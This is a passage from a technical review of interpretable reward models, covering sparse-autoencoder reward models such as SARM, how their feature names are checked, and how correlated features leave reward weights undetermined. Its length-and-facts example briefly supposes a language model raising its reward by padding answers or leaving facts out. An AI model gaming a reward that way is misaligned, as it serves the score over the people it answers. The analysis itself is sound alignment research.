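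None of these studies tested whether separate curves predict people's own choices between texts better than separate lines do. The test would take little compute on a dataset like HH-RLHF once a language model had rated the answers. One could fit 14 lines, 14 curves and an unrestricted network to the same ratings, and train an ordinary reward model on the text of the same comparisons. Comparing the first three models would show what curves and interactions add, and comparing them with the reward model would show how much the ratings had left out.

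## Language models: adding up features found inside the network

Developers can look for features inside the network that reads the answer, instead of asking a scorer to rate named qualities. A sparse autoencoder converts the network's unlabelled internal numbers into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Developers hope that each nonzero entry corresponds to something a person can name.

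### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Llama 8B the list has 4,096 entries, and a single entry usually responds to several unrelated concepts. The method is based on the superposition hypothesis, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than the list has entries, so each concept corresponds to a pattern across the whole list, called a direction, and the hidden state is the sum of the patterns for the few concepts that are active.

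A sparse autoencoder tries to undo that addition. In the version that matters most here, it computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state and $b$ is a learned offset. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ produces one number per feature, and there are many more features than entries in $x$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so $\hat{x}$ is a sum of the active features' directions. Training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, which does not measure whether the features make sense to people.

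For example, a hidden state might have two entries, $(1.8, 2.4)$, and three features might have directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the encoder uses the same directions and $b$ is zero, it produces 1.8, 2.4 and $0.6 \times 1.8 + 0.8 \times 2.4 = 3.0$. With $k = 1$ only the third feature stays active, and $3 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ reproduces the hidden state exactly, so one active feature replaces two unlabelled numbers.

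### SARM, a reward model built on these features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put such an encoder inside a reward model, which they call SARM. The score for answer $a$ to question $q$ is

$$r(q,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, z_i(q,a).$$

Each term is a straight line through zero, so SARM is an additive model with linear shape functions. If the third feature in the example had a weight of −0.5, it would lower the score by 1.5 points.

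The score is a sum over internal features, but not over parts of the text. Half of Llama's layers process the question and answer together before the encoder is applied, so adding one sentence can change any activation, and the effect depends on the rest of the text. The score would pass Di Cecco's four-score test if one activation were swapped between two answers, but generally not if a paragraph were swapped. A single feature can also combine length with the difficulty of the question, as a prompted scorer's rating can. TopK also makes the features depend on each other, since a newly active feature displaces the weakest one.

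In the first of two training stages, Zhang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 50 million sequences of web text, using hidden states from the middle layer of Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used only the hidden state at the last token of each sentence, where they expected the network to represent the whole sentence. The autoencoder has 16 times as many features as the hidden state has entries, and $k$ is 3/64 of the number of entries. For the 8B model, that makes 65,536 features, of which 192 are active at a time.

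In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues removed the layers above the middle, attached the encoder and a linear output, and trained on 80,000 comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. They froze the encoder but kept training the layers below it. The loss did not require those layers to produce hidden states that the autoencoder could reconstruct, so they could learn to pass useful information through any of the features. A feature that responded to apologies in the first stage might respond to something else by the end. Zhang and colleagues named the features once this stage was finished, so the names at least describe the final model.

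*IR³* (2026) also produces an additive scorecard, but starts from a finished reward function with a linear output $w \cdot h$ and trains the autoencoder on its hidden states $h$. Leaving out constants, the score then splits into

$$w \cdot h = \sum_i (w \cdot d_i)\, z_i + w \cdot (h - \hat{h}),$$

where $d_i$ is feature $i$'s direction. The last term is whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce, and no feature accounts for it. The method's training loss penalises errors along $w$ to keep this term small. SARM has no such remainder, because its score comes from the features alone.

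### SARM's accuracy

Zhang and colleagues tested SARM on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. The table gives the overall score and scores for four of the six categories. The "ties" category uses questions with several equally good answers.

| Model | Overall | Factuality | Math | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM, from Llama 8B | 73.6 | 68.5 | 63.9 | 91.3 | 79.6 |
| … autoencoder trained on all tokens | 71.5 | 68.0 | 62.3 | 92.9 | 72.5 |
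| … random encoder | 68.4 | 65.7 | 64.5 | 88.9 | 64.9 |
| Skywork 8B (ordinary reward model) | 71.8 | 69.7 | 60.1 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| ArmoRM | 66.5 | 65.7 | 66.1 | 82.2 | 66.3 |

The Skywork model is the closest ordinary model to compare with SARM, since SARM learned from the Skywork developers' preference data. SARM leads it by 1.8 points with just over half as many parameters. More than two-thirds of that lead comes from the ties category, and the average lead across the other five categories is 0.7 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that making the model interpretable did not reduce its quality. The fairest test would put an ordinary linear output on the same half of Llama and train it on the same comparisons, but they don't report one. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives a higher score, 87.0, for a newer Skywork model built on Llama 8B. That model learned from different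 data, so the gap is weak evidence of how much quality is lost by computing the reward as a sum.

A version of SARM that replaces the pretrained features with a random encoder layer of the same size still beats ArmoRM. Much of SARM's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on meaningful features. Pretraining the encoder adds 5.2 points, and nearly half of that gain comes from ties.

The extended version of the paper (2025) varies the design on the 3B model. Taking hidden states from layer 7 instead of layer 14 cuts the score from 62.5 to 36.2, while layer 21 raises it to 64.2. The number of features hardly matters. The score is 63.0 with 8 times as many features as entries and 63.9 with 24 times as many. (The scores listed for 32 times as many are almost identical to those for layer 28, so one row is probably a copying error.) Keeping 48 features active instead of 144 lowers the score by only 0.5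 points, so a developer who wanted people to read the sums could make each one a third as long with little loss.

### Changing a preference by editing one weight

Multiplying feature $i$'s weight by a constant $c$ changes an answer's score by exactly $(c-1)\,w_i z_i$, so the score doesn't change if the feature is inactive. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a safety feature, which they chose because its activity best separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones in a set of safety comparisons. They scaled its weight and rescored RewardBench 2.

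The edit clearly raised the scores of preferred answers to safety questions and barely moved the scores of all the other answers, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence of precise control. But the edit could change a preference only by changing the gap between the scores of two answers to the same question. The other answers included the rejected answers to safety questions, mixed with answers to every other kind of question, so a shift in the rejected answers' scores would be hard to see. Zhang and colleagues report a pair of score distributions but not the accuracy before and after the edit, so the result doesn't show how many preferences changed or whether any other skill suffered.

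*Preference Instability in Reward Models* did measure side effects, for a different kind of edit to four ordinary reward models. The researchers made small changes to answers that reversed a model's preference without changing what the answers said, such as swapping synonyms or adding a sentence that called the answer safe. They found the autoencoder features that became more active after these changes and suppressed them at layer 12. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench 2 for the two strongest models, as ranges over two datasets and two kinds of change:

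| Reward model | Unedited | Features suppressed | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 87.0 | 80.4–81.4 | 86.4–87.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B | 83.0 | 57.9–59.8 | 82.6–84.3 |

Suppression lowered the Qwen model's score by about 24 points but had little effect on the two weaker models, which scored 27.8 and 41.8 before it. Some of the drop may be unrelated to the chosen features, because the method also replaces the hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which gives the later layers an imperfect copy. SARM avoids this problem because no layers come after its features.

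The learned correction keeps the original score and adds a weighted sum of all the rescaled feature activations. It mostly avoided the loss and usually restored more of the reversed preferences. But it spreads the edit across all the features, so there is no single named weight for a person to check. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) notes that researchers usually learn how reliable such edits are only by making them and measuring the results.

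None of these experiments involved training a language model on the edited reward. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying reward models, lists this as an open question. A reward model that no longer favours long answers in a test might still favour them when a language model is trained to maximise its scores.

### Explaining datasets with 32 features

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to explain a dataset of comparisons by finding what people's recorded choices have in common. Nobody trains a language model on the method's scores.

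They studied seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit replies, and votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, and for each pair of answers they subtracted one list from the other. A separate autoencoder for each dataset then represented these differences using 32 features, with about four active per pair. A feature can be positive or negative, depending on which answer has more of the property it represents.

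To name a feature, GPT-5 read five pairs in which it was strongly active and described what set the two answers apart. The researchers then estimated the feature's effect on people's choices with

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in length. Without that term, a feature that tends to go with long answers could take credit for the effect of length.

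A logistic regression on all 32 features doesn't quite give each answer a score, so it only resembles an additive reward model. Suppose a feature counts as active only when two answers differ by more than 1 on it, and answers A, B and C have values of 1.2, 0.6 and 0. A and B then appear equal, as do B and C, but A and C differ, which is impossible if each answer has a single score.

The next table shows how well different models predicted choices on the five datasets the researchers analysed most closely. The measure is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The embedding column shows results for a logistic regression on all 1,536 differences, and the unrestricted model is a reward model trained from Llama 3B.

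| Dataset | 32 features | Embedding | Unrestricted model | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

On average the features achieve an AUC of 0.672, against 0.766 for the unrestricted model, or 67% of that model's improvement over chance. About two-thirds of the shortfall arises before the autoencoder is applied, because the embeddings lack information that the reward model can use. The rest comes from reducing 1,536 numbers to 32 features. The embeddings cover only the answers. On HH-RLHF, where the gap is largest, letting the question interact with the answer raised the embedding model's AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. The shortfall would probably be larger if mathematics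 and coding questions were included, since embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct.

### Preferences that nobody wanted

The strongest preference in the LMArena votes was against refusals, which were 31 percentage points less likely to win. In the pairs where this feature was most active, Movva and colleagues found that one answer had correctly refused a toxic request while the other often contained unsafe material. Most people had voted for the unsafe answer. Three of the five strongest features in this dataset were potentially unsafe in this way.

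Some of the other results are easy to misread. In the Community Alignment dataset, people from several countries compared answers written to reflect different values, and mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest that this was because sustainability had little to do with the questions. Political opposition seems a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of these people described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise the topic where it is relevant.

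The datasets also contradict each other. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine such datasets, and a single additive model fitted to the mixture would have one weight for joking, which might not fit any of the datasets.

Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to edit the training data instead of a model's weights. They reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest, then trained a new unrestricted reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, which is still poor but above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the other categories stayed within the margin of error. This is better evidence of control than SARM's shifted distributions because the researchers measured correct preferences and checked for side effects. The edit also depended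 less on the feature's name, since they had read examples of the pairs they were changing.

### Checking the names

GPT-4o named SARM's features by describing the pattern in texts that activated each one, and rated the pattern's consistency from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues did not test the descriptions on new texts, or on texts that left the feature inactive. Their published examples suggest that some descriptions may be inaccurate. GPT-4o found no clear deviations in a feature labelled "ethical considerations", but one of its three example texts is an offer to answer any other questions. With a positive weight, this feature may partly reward polite endings. The features for "calculations and programming" and "general advice" share an example, a sentence about code being easy to maintain. The feature for "derogatory and offensive" text activates on a mild joke about three nationalities in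 a bar.

All three examples for the calculations feature come from the end of an explanation or solution, and two of them state a final answer, so the feature might respond to finished solutions more than to mathematics. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes a similar problem with an autoencoder trained on a language model's attempts at reasoning, which were judged good or bad by the reward they had earned. The features that separated good attempts from bad ones mostly reflected whether the attempt contained a complete, well-formed answer.

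Movva and colleagues tested their feature descriptions. For each one, GPT-5 mini read 300 pairs of answers that had not been used to write the description and judged which answer in each pair had more of the described property. The researchers measured how closely these judgments correlated with the feature's activity and dropped any description whose correlation was not statistically significant. On average, 19.6 of the 32 descriptions passed. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, even though a description at that level accounts for only 3% of the variation in the feature. The average correlation was 0.33. Even a good description can't reach 1 on this test, because the judge has only three possible verdicts while the feature varies continuously.

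For some comparisons in Community Alignment, the people who made the choice also wrote down their reasons. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, while 33.3% matched at least one of an equal number of inactive features. Three outside researchers also rated 47 of the most predictive features and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. But they judged whether each description was clear, and a clear description can still be wrong.

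The models that check names make mistakes too. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a 2025 paper on models that describe features, examined descriptions that an automatic judge had rejected. Poor reference labels, written by another language model, caused 43.5% of these rejections, and errors by the judge caused another 11%. These percentages cover only rejected descriptions, so they don't give an overall error rate for names.

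### Random features with good names

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether a good description of a feature shows that the autoencoder has found something real. They trained some autoencoders normally and others with the feature directions held close to random starting values. A language model described each feature from example texts, and another used the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the normal autoencoders and 87% for the nearly random ones. The two kinds of autoencoder also did about equally well at isolating known concepts and at changing a single fact in the network's output.

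With tens of thousands of features, some will line up with recognisable topics by chance. A description can then be correct about when a feature is active, even if the network doesn't use that feature as a unit. This is less of a problem for SARM because its score is a sum of these features, whether or not Llama used them before. SARM scored 5.2 points lower with a random encoder, so pretraining found something useful for predicting preferences. But Zhang and colleagues did not name the random version's features, so we don't know whether those names would have looked just as convincing.

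In a second test, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, the TopK sparse autoencoder, the type SARM uses, recovered 99.9% of them, while three other types recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. The missed features were mostly rare, and a reward model's worst faults may involve rare features, such as an unusual kind of dangerous request. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not rejecting the method.

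Zhang and colleagues accept part of the objection, acknowledging that training without labels doesn't guarantee that features will match human concepts, and that some may need further analysis or adjustment. Movva and colleagues call their descriptions a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values. They also found similar features when they changed the random seed or the embedding model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from October 2026, warns that finding a feature repeatedly doesn't validate its meaning. It treats a description as a hypothesis to test on new examples, including ones that seem likely to activate the feature but shouldn't.

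### Can anyone audit 65,536 terms?

Reading all of SARM's features at two minutes each would take almost 2,200 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. The list of names is also incomplete, because Zhang and colleagues could name only features that were active on their test dataset. A feature that was inactive there could still affect the score of another answer.

Checking one comparison is more realistic, as with the ranking models. At most 384 features are active, and sorting them by contribution helps if a few dominate. If one named feature adds 1 point and 150 obscure ones subtract 0.01 points each, the net effect is a loss of half a point, and the top of the sorted list is misleading. Zhang and colleagues don't report how concentrated the contributions are. *reward-lens* proposes measuring this for reward models in general by testing how many features are needed to explain most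 of the variation in the score.

Movva and colleagues' 32 features would take about an hour to read, but they recover only part of the unrestricted model's predictive power. Nobody has yet shown what number of features between 32 and 65,536 would make a reward model both accurate and practical to check in full.

Examining features may also be no better for finding faults than reading answers that score highly. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier study of a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF, found that the model penalised web addresses and gave extra points for adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer. Removing the relevant features usually explained only part of the change in score. In the comments on the post, one reader pointed out that developers already find such faults by reading and editing examples. The author replied that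 features help to isolate an effect, since deleting a phrase may also remove punctuation that the model rewards. Another reader used a simple text search to find the likely source of the penalty on web addresses. A web address appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 comparisons, and only in the preferred answer in 199.

Movva and colleagues later compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which needs no autoencoder and prompts a language model to propose principles behind people's choices. Across five datasets, 43 of the 50 leading features from their method predicted choices after controlling for the others, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI also failed to identify LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers.

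## Correlated features: different curves that fit equally well

Movva and colleagues included length in their regressions so that they would not attribute its effect to a feature common in long answers. This works only if some long answers lack the feature or some short answers have it. If two features always rise and fall together, many different pairs of curves predict the recorded choices equally well, and someone who sees only one pair can't tell that the others exist.

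### How credit moves between curves

This condition is concurvity, in which a sum of curves of other features can imitate a curve of one feature. Zhang, Martinelli and John define it with a set of functions $h_1, \dots, h_K$, not all constant, such that for every option in the data

$$h_i(x_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x_j).$$

Take any fitted additive score, add $\Delta h_i$ to curve $i$, and subtract $\Delta h_j$ from each of the others:

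$$\big[f_i(x_i) + \Delta h_i(x_i)\big] + \sum_{j\neq i}\big[f_j(x_j) - \Delta h_j(x_j)\big] = \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \Delta\Big[h_i(x_i) - \sum_{j\neq i}h_j(x_j)\Big].$$

The last bracket is zero for every option, so the predictions stay the same whatever the value of $\Delta$. Different values can steepen, flatten or invert curve $i$. In real data the bracket is usually only approximately zero, so changing $\Delta$ changes the predictions slightly.

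Different curves can fit equally well even when the features are uncorrelated, so checking correlations isn't enough. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) used a standard normal variable $Z$ as one feature and $|Z|$ as the other. The two are uncorrelated, but a V-shaped curve for the first reproduces the second exactly. When they trained a neural additive model to predict $|Z|$, the outputs of its two curves had a correlation of 0.92.

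*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes population concurvity, where the features are related in the population, from empirical concurvity, where two flexible curves happen to agree at the training points. More data can remove only the empirical kind, and the sample size needed depends on how flexible the curves are.

### The condition for comparisons

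A reward model trained on comparisons depends only on differences between two options, so the condition is easier to meet. For every training pair with feature values $a$ and $b$, it requires only

$$h_i(a_i) - h_i(b_i) = \sum_{j\neq i}\big[h_j(a_j) - h_j(b_j)\big].$$

The two sides of the original condition may now differ by a constant, and the constant may change from one question to the next, because it cancels within each pair. Here are two questions with two answers each:

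| | Facts | Length (hundreds of words) |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, answer A | 4 | 7 |
| Question 1, answer B | 2 | 5 |
| Question 2, answer A | 10 | 4 |
| Question 2, answer B | 8 | 2 |

Within each pair, the answer with two more facts is also 200 words longer, so the effects of facts and length are hard to separate. The correlation between facts and length across all four answers, −0.61, doesn't reveal this problem. A developer therefore needs to check the correlations between the within-pair differences.

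Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turn this into a number, the connectivity degree. For a linear Bradley–Terry model it is

$$\lambda = \min_{w}\ \frac{w^\top \Sigma_P\, w}{w^\top \Sigma_Q\, w},$$

where $\Sigma_P$ describes how features differ within training pairs and $\Sigma_Q$ how they vary among the answers on which developers will use or test the model. If $\lambda$ is zero, one can change the weights without affecting any training prediction and still change the scores in use. The formula also covers curves made of steps, since each step is a feature with its own weight.

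Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the model's squared error that is proportional to $1/\lambda$, provided the model can represent the true score. Suppose two features vary independently when the model is used, but their differences in the training pairs have a correlation of 0.9. Then $\lambda$ is a tenth of what it would be with no correlation, and the bound is ten times as large.

### Length and number of facts

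Suppose length and number of facts always rise together in the training pairs, and both are scaled so that an answer that leads by $d$ on one also leads by $d$ on the other. With weights $w_L$ and $w_F$, the difference in score is $(w_L + w_F)\,d$, which depends on the weights only through their sum. The table compares four models on a pair with $d = 2$, then shows how an answer's score changes if its writer adds three units of length and no facts.

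| Weights (length, facts) | Chance for the longer answer | Gain from padding |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 88% | +3 |
| (½, ½) | 88% | +1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 88% | 0 |
| (2, −1) | 88% | +6 |

All four sets of weights give the same prediction for every pair of this kind, so testing on more such pairs can't distinguish them. But a language model can raise its reward by padding under the weights (1, 0), though not under (0, 1). Under (2, −1), it can also raise its reward by leaving facts out. Correlated features can produce wrong signs like this −1, as in the hypotension study.

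Training still has to produce one model. Weight decay, in its simplest form, penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for (1, 0), ½ for (½, ½) and 5 for (2, −1). It therefore favours the even split, and a developer who retrained the model 20 times would probably get about (½, ½) every time. That agreement would come from the penalty and would not show whether people care about length. The difference between these weightings begins to matter when a developer trains a language model on the score, because that training can produce long answers with few facts, which never occurred in the comparisons.

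### Two sets of features with similar errors

Zhang and colleagues show the same problem with curves. They generated data with seven features and a target that depends directly on only three:

$$Y = 2X_1^2 + X_5^3 + 2\sin(X_6) + \text{noise}.$$

The fifth feature is nearly a function of the third, since $X_5 = X_3^2$ plus a little noise. A curve close to $X_3^6$ can therefore stand in for $X_5^3$. They trained neural additive models on three sets of features, five times each:

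| Features | Test error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 | 0.010 |
| 1, 5 and 6 | 0.528 | 0.012 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 0.539 | 0.009 |

The noise in the target has a standard deviation of 0.5, so all three models are close to the best possible error. The difference in error between the two smaller models is about as large as the variation between training runs. But one model's plots show a curve for $X_5$ and leave out $X_3$, while the other's do the reverse, so someone using them to decide which feature to change would reach opposite conclusions. Choosing the model with the lower error would select the right features here, but the margin is so small that the other model could easily have the lower error on another sample.

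### Correlations between rated qualities

Human ratings of answers give some idea of how common the problem is. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe a public dataset of 21,362 answers that people rated from 0 to 4 on five qualities. The table shows how strongly each of the other four, and the answer's length, correlates with helpfulness, in this dataset and in the earlier HelpSteer:

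| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 have a correlation of 0.943. In a linear regression that used both as features, this would make each weight's standard error three times as large as with uncorrelated features, so the same precision would take nine times as much data. ArmoRM also has separate ratings for helpfulness and correctness. If these are as strongly correlated in its training data, a large weight on one and a small weight on the other may mean very little.

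The small remaining difference between the two qualities may also be partly noise. Agreement between two people rating the same answer was about 0.79 for each quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Length is much less of a problem in these data. Its correlation with helpfulness is only 0.08, and since helpfulness nearly equals correctness, length can't be strongly correlated with correctness either. A model trained on answers like these could separate length from correctness, unlike one trained on the pairs in the length-and-facts example. However, these correlations cover all answers, and the correlations between differences within pairs could be higher or lower.

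They also depend on who wrote the answers. The answers in HelpSteer2 came from stronger language models and were nearly all coherent, with an average coherence rating of 3.64 out of 4. Wang and colleagues think this is why coherence became a weaker predictor of helpfulness. When a quality hardly varies, the data provide little evidence about its curve, even if people would object strongly to an incoherent answer.

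### Constraints and penalties

Several methods choose one set of curves from the many that fit. The mildest, orthogonality constraints, require the model's curves and heat maps to be centred. This determines where constants belong, but not how to divide credit between correlated features. In the length-and-facts example, one can centre both curves with any of the four sets of weights.

Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023) give a similar medical example in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*. They predicted deaths in intensive care from measurements that included bicarbonate and the anion gap, which is sodium minus the sum of chloride and bicarbonate. Low bicarbonate therefore tends to come with a high anion gap. A model with an orthogonality constraint kept separate effects for both measurements, and Bouchiat and colleagues suggest such constraints may have trouble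 with redundant features.

Siems and colleagues go further and penalise curves whose outputs are correlated. They add to the loss a multiple of

$$R_\perp = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\,\text{Corr}\big(f_i(x_i),\, f_j(x_j)\big)\big|,$$

the average absolute correlation between pairs of curves. If every correlation is zero, none of the fitted curves can be a weighted sum of the others, unless it is flat.

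The penalty was tested on a target that depends only on the first of two features. When the features were independent, the penalty changed almost nothing. When their correlation was 0.9, the penalised model usually assigned the effect to the first feature. When they were identical, it assigned the effect to one of them arbitrarily.

For length and facts, the penalty would rule out (½, ½), because the two curves' outputs would be perfectly correlated, and lead to either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The resulting model would either ignore padding or reward it at twice the rate of the even split, and a developer couldn't predict which from the comparisons.

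On California house prices, cutting the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 raised the error by about 10%. That is substantial, since an ordinary neural additive model trailed a deep network by 14% on the same data. But the curves became easier to read. The curves for population and number of households, which largely cancelled each other out without the penalty, were both nearly flat with it. The importance of most features also varied less over 60 random starting points. For some closely related pairs, such as latitude and longitude, the importances fell into two clusters, which suggests that different runs picked different features.

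Uncorrelated curves can still mislead. Zhang and colleagues applied the penalty to the score

$$\min(x_1, x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2,$$

where the features have a correlation of 0.9. This is roughly a judge who scores an option by its worse quality. Raising the lower feature by one point adds 0.9, until it catches up with the other, and raising the higher one subtracts 0.1. The best straight-line fit gives each feature a slope of +0.4, halfway between the two, which is wrong for both.

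As Zhang and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the curves became less correlated, but their outputs still depended on each other nonlinearly, so each feature's separate contribution remained unclear. They suggest also penalizing nonlinear dependence, but that could not add the missing interaction to the model. Di Cecco proposes combining the correlation penalty with his own penalty on interactions, but has not tested the combination.

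The curves aren't always this uncertain. Di Cecco compared four ways of fitting an additive model, including smooth neural networks and step-shaped trees, and found that their curves agreed closely. Agreement between such different methods makes a training failure unlikely. It is weaker evidence that the curves for correlated features are right, because all the methods may split the shared effect between those features in a similar way.

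### Uncertainty bands

A band around each curve could show that the data don't determine it, but only if the band allows for changes in the other curves. Bouchiat and colleagues compute each band with the other curves held fixed. They explain the choice with two unknown numbers, $b_1$ and $b_2$, whose sum should be close to 20. If $b_1$ goes up, $b_2$ can come down by the same amount. With the values in their example, the standard deviation of $b_1$ is about 7 when both numbers can vary and about 1 when $b_2$ is fixed.

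They prefer the narrower version because they want a band to show uncertainty about a curve's shape, without the vertical shifts that other curves can offset. But when features are correlated, the narrower version hides the trade-off that a reader most needs to see. In the length-and-facts example, the band around the length curve would be narrow because only one length curve fits once the facts curve is fixed.

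Their model also drops features that add little. In the intensive-care data, it used the anion gap and gave bicarbonate a flat curve. When they retrained it without the anion gap, the predicted risk rose at low levels of bicarbonate. The original curve was flat because bicarbonate added little once the model included the anion gap, but a doctor could easily read it as evidence that low bicarbonate is harmless.

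Bouchiat and colleagues acknowledge that the true uncertainties of different curves may be strongly related, and they use these relationships to pick pairs of features for interaction terms. But correlated features could produce the same relationships without any interaction. In *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, Kuskova (2026) argues that whether an interaction can be identified in time-series models depends on which combinations of inputs occur in the data, not on the particular network. In her data on development indicators, the combinations were varied enough in principle, but the interactions still changed from one random start to the next.

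Bouchiat and colleagues found that repeatedly training neural additive models with ordinary hidden units tended to produce very similar curves, so plotting many retrained models together can make the curves look more certain than they are.

### Showing a set of near-equal models

Another approach is to look for the disagreement deliberately. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes all the models whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best, such as 1%. The models' curves are made of steps, so each model is a list of step heights. The paper approximates the set of good lists with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere centred near the best model. Concurvity makes the ellipsoid long in some direction, which for length and facts would be along the line $w_L + w_F = 1$.

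A program can use the ellipsoid to calculate the lowest and highest importance that a feature has in any good model. In diabetes data, blood glucose was the most important feature in every good model. Length and facts would each have a minimum importance of zero, so a developer would know that the comparisons don't show whether either one matters.

Comparing models in the set can also reveal doubtful details. One intensive-care model had a sharp dip near 330 in its curve for blood oxygenation, close to the drop that Agarwal and colleagues traced to missing values. Zhong and colleagues sampled 10,000 good models and found that the curve jumped down at that point in 7,012 of them and up in some of the others. Only about 0.01% of the data fell in that step, so its height barely affected the loss. The cause here is scarce data rather than concurvity, but a single plot would be equally misleading.

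A developer can choose among the good models. For example, Zhong and colleagues let users require that a curve only fall, then find a model in the set that complies. Someone who objects to rewarding length could require a flat length curve and get the weights (0, 1), with no loss of accuracy. This is safer than deleting the curve by hand. Deleting length from (½, ½) leaves (0, ½), which gives facts half the weight they have in (0, 1) and lowers the prediction for the worked pair from 88% to 73%.

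The choice still depends on the developer's view about length, and other developers might choose differently. Zhong and colleagues also do not settle how a person could take in so many possible models, because each way of dividing the features into steps adds more. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless think showing experts several solutions is the best compromise for now.

### Collecting comparisons that separate the features

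New comparisons can distinguish between weights that fit the old ones equally well. If two answers contain the same facts but one is two units longer, the weights (1, 0) give the longer answer an 88% chance of winning, (½, ½) gives it 73%, and (0, 1) gives it 50%. In 20 such comparisons, the longer answer should win about 18 times under (1, 0) and 10 times under (0, 1), so even a small experiment would usually tell these two apart. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends collecting controlled comparisons of this kind, arguing that changes to a model's architecture have limited benefits.

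Pukdee and colleagues found some evidence in a simulation that the choice of pairs matters. They varied how good the rejected options tended to be. The connectivity degree was 3.3 when the rejected options were chosen uniformly, but only 0.03 when they were extremely poor and 0.006 when they were extremely good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

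They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets, using a language model's internal activations as features, and tested them on UltraFeedback. SHP had more than four times the connectivity of HH-RLHF, and the model trained on it reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for HH-RLHF. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82.2% even though its connectivity was lower than SHP's. They attribute this higher accuracy partly to larger gaps between scores. With only four datasets, connectivity is best treated as a warning sign.

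Controlled pairs are hard to make. A writer who adds 200 words without adding a fact will probably also make the answer less readable, so length and readability may be correlated in the new pairs. Pukdee and colleagues add that a dataset may not suit the Bradley–Terry model if someone produced each preferred answer by editing the rejected one. Controlled edits may still work if people judge the pairs afterwards, because their choices can follow the model.

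### Why the axioms don't identify the curves

Under the stricter reading, the axioms of Cousins and colleagues guarantee that a person's score is a sum of curves. The proof can isolate each curve because the axioms apply to every possible pair of patients, including pairs no one has ever been shown.

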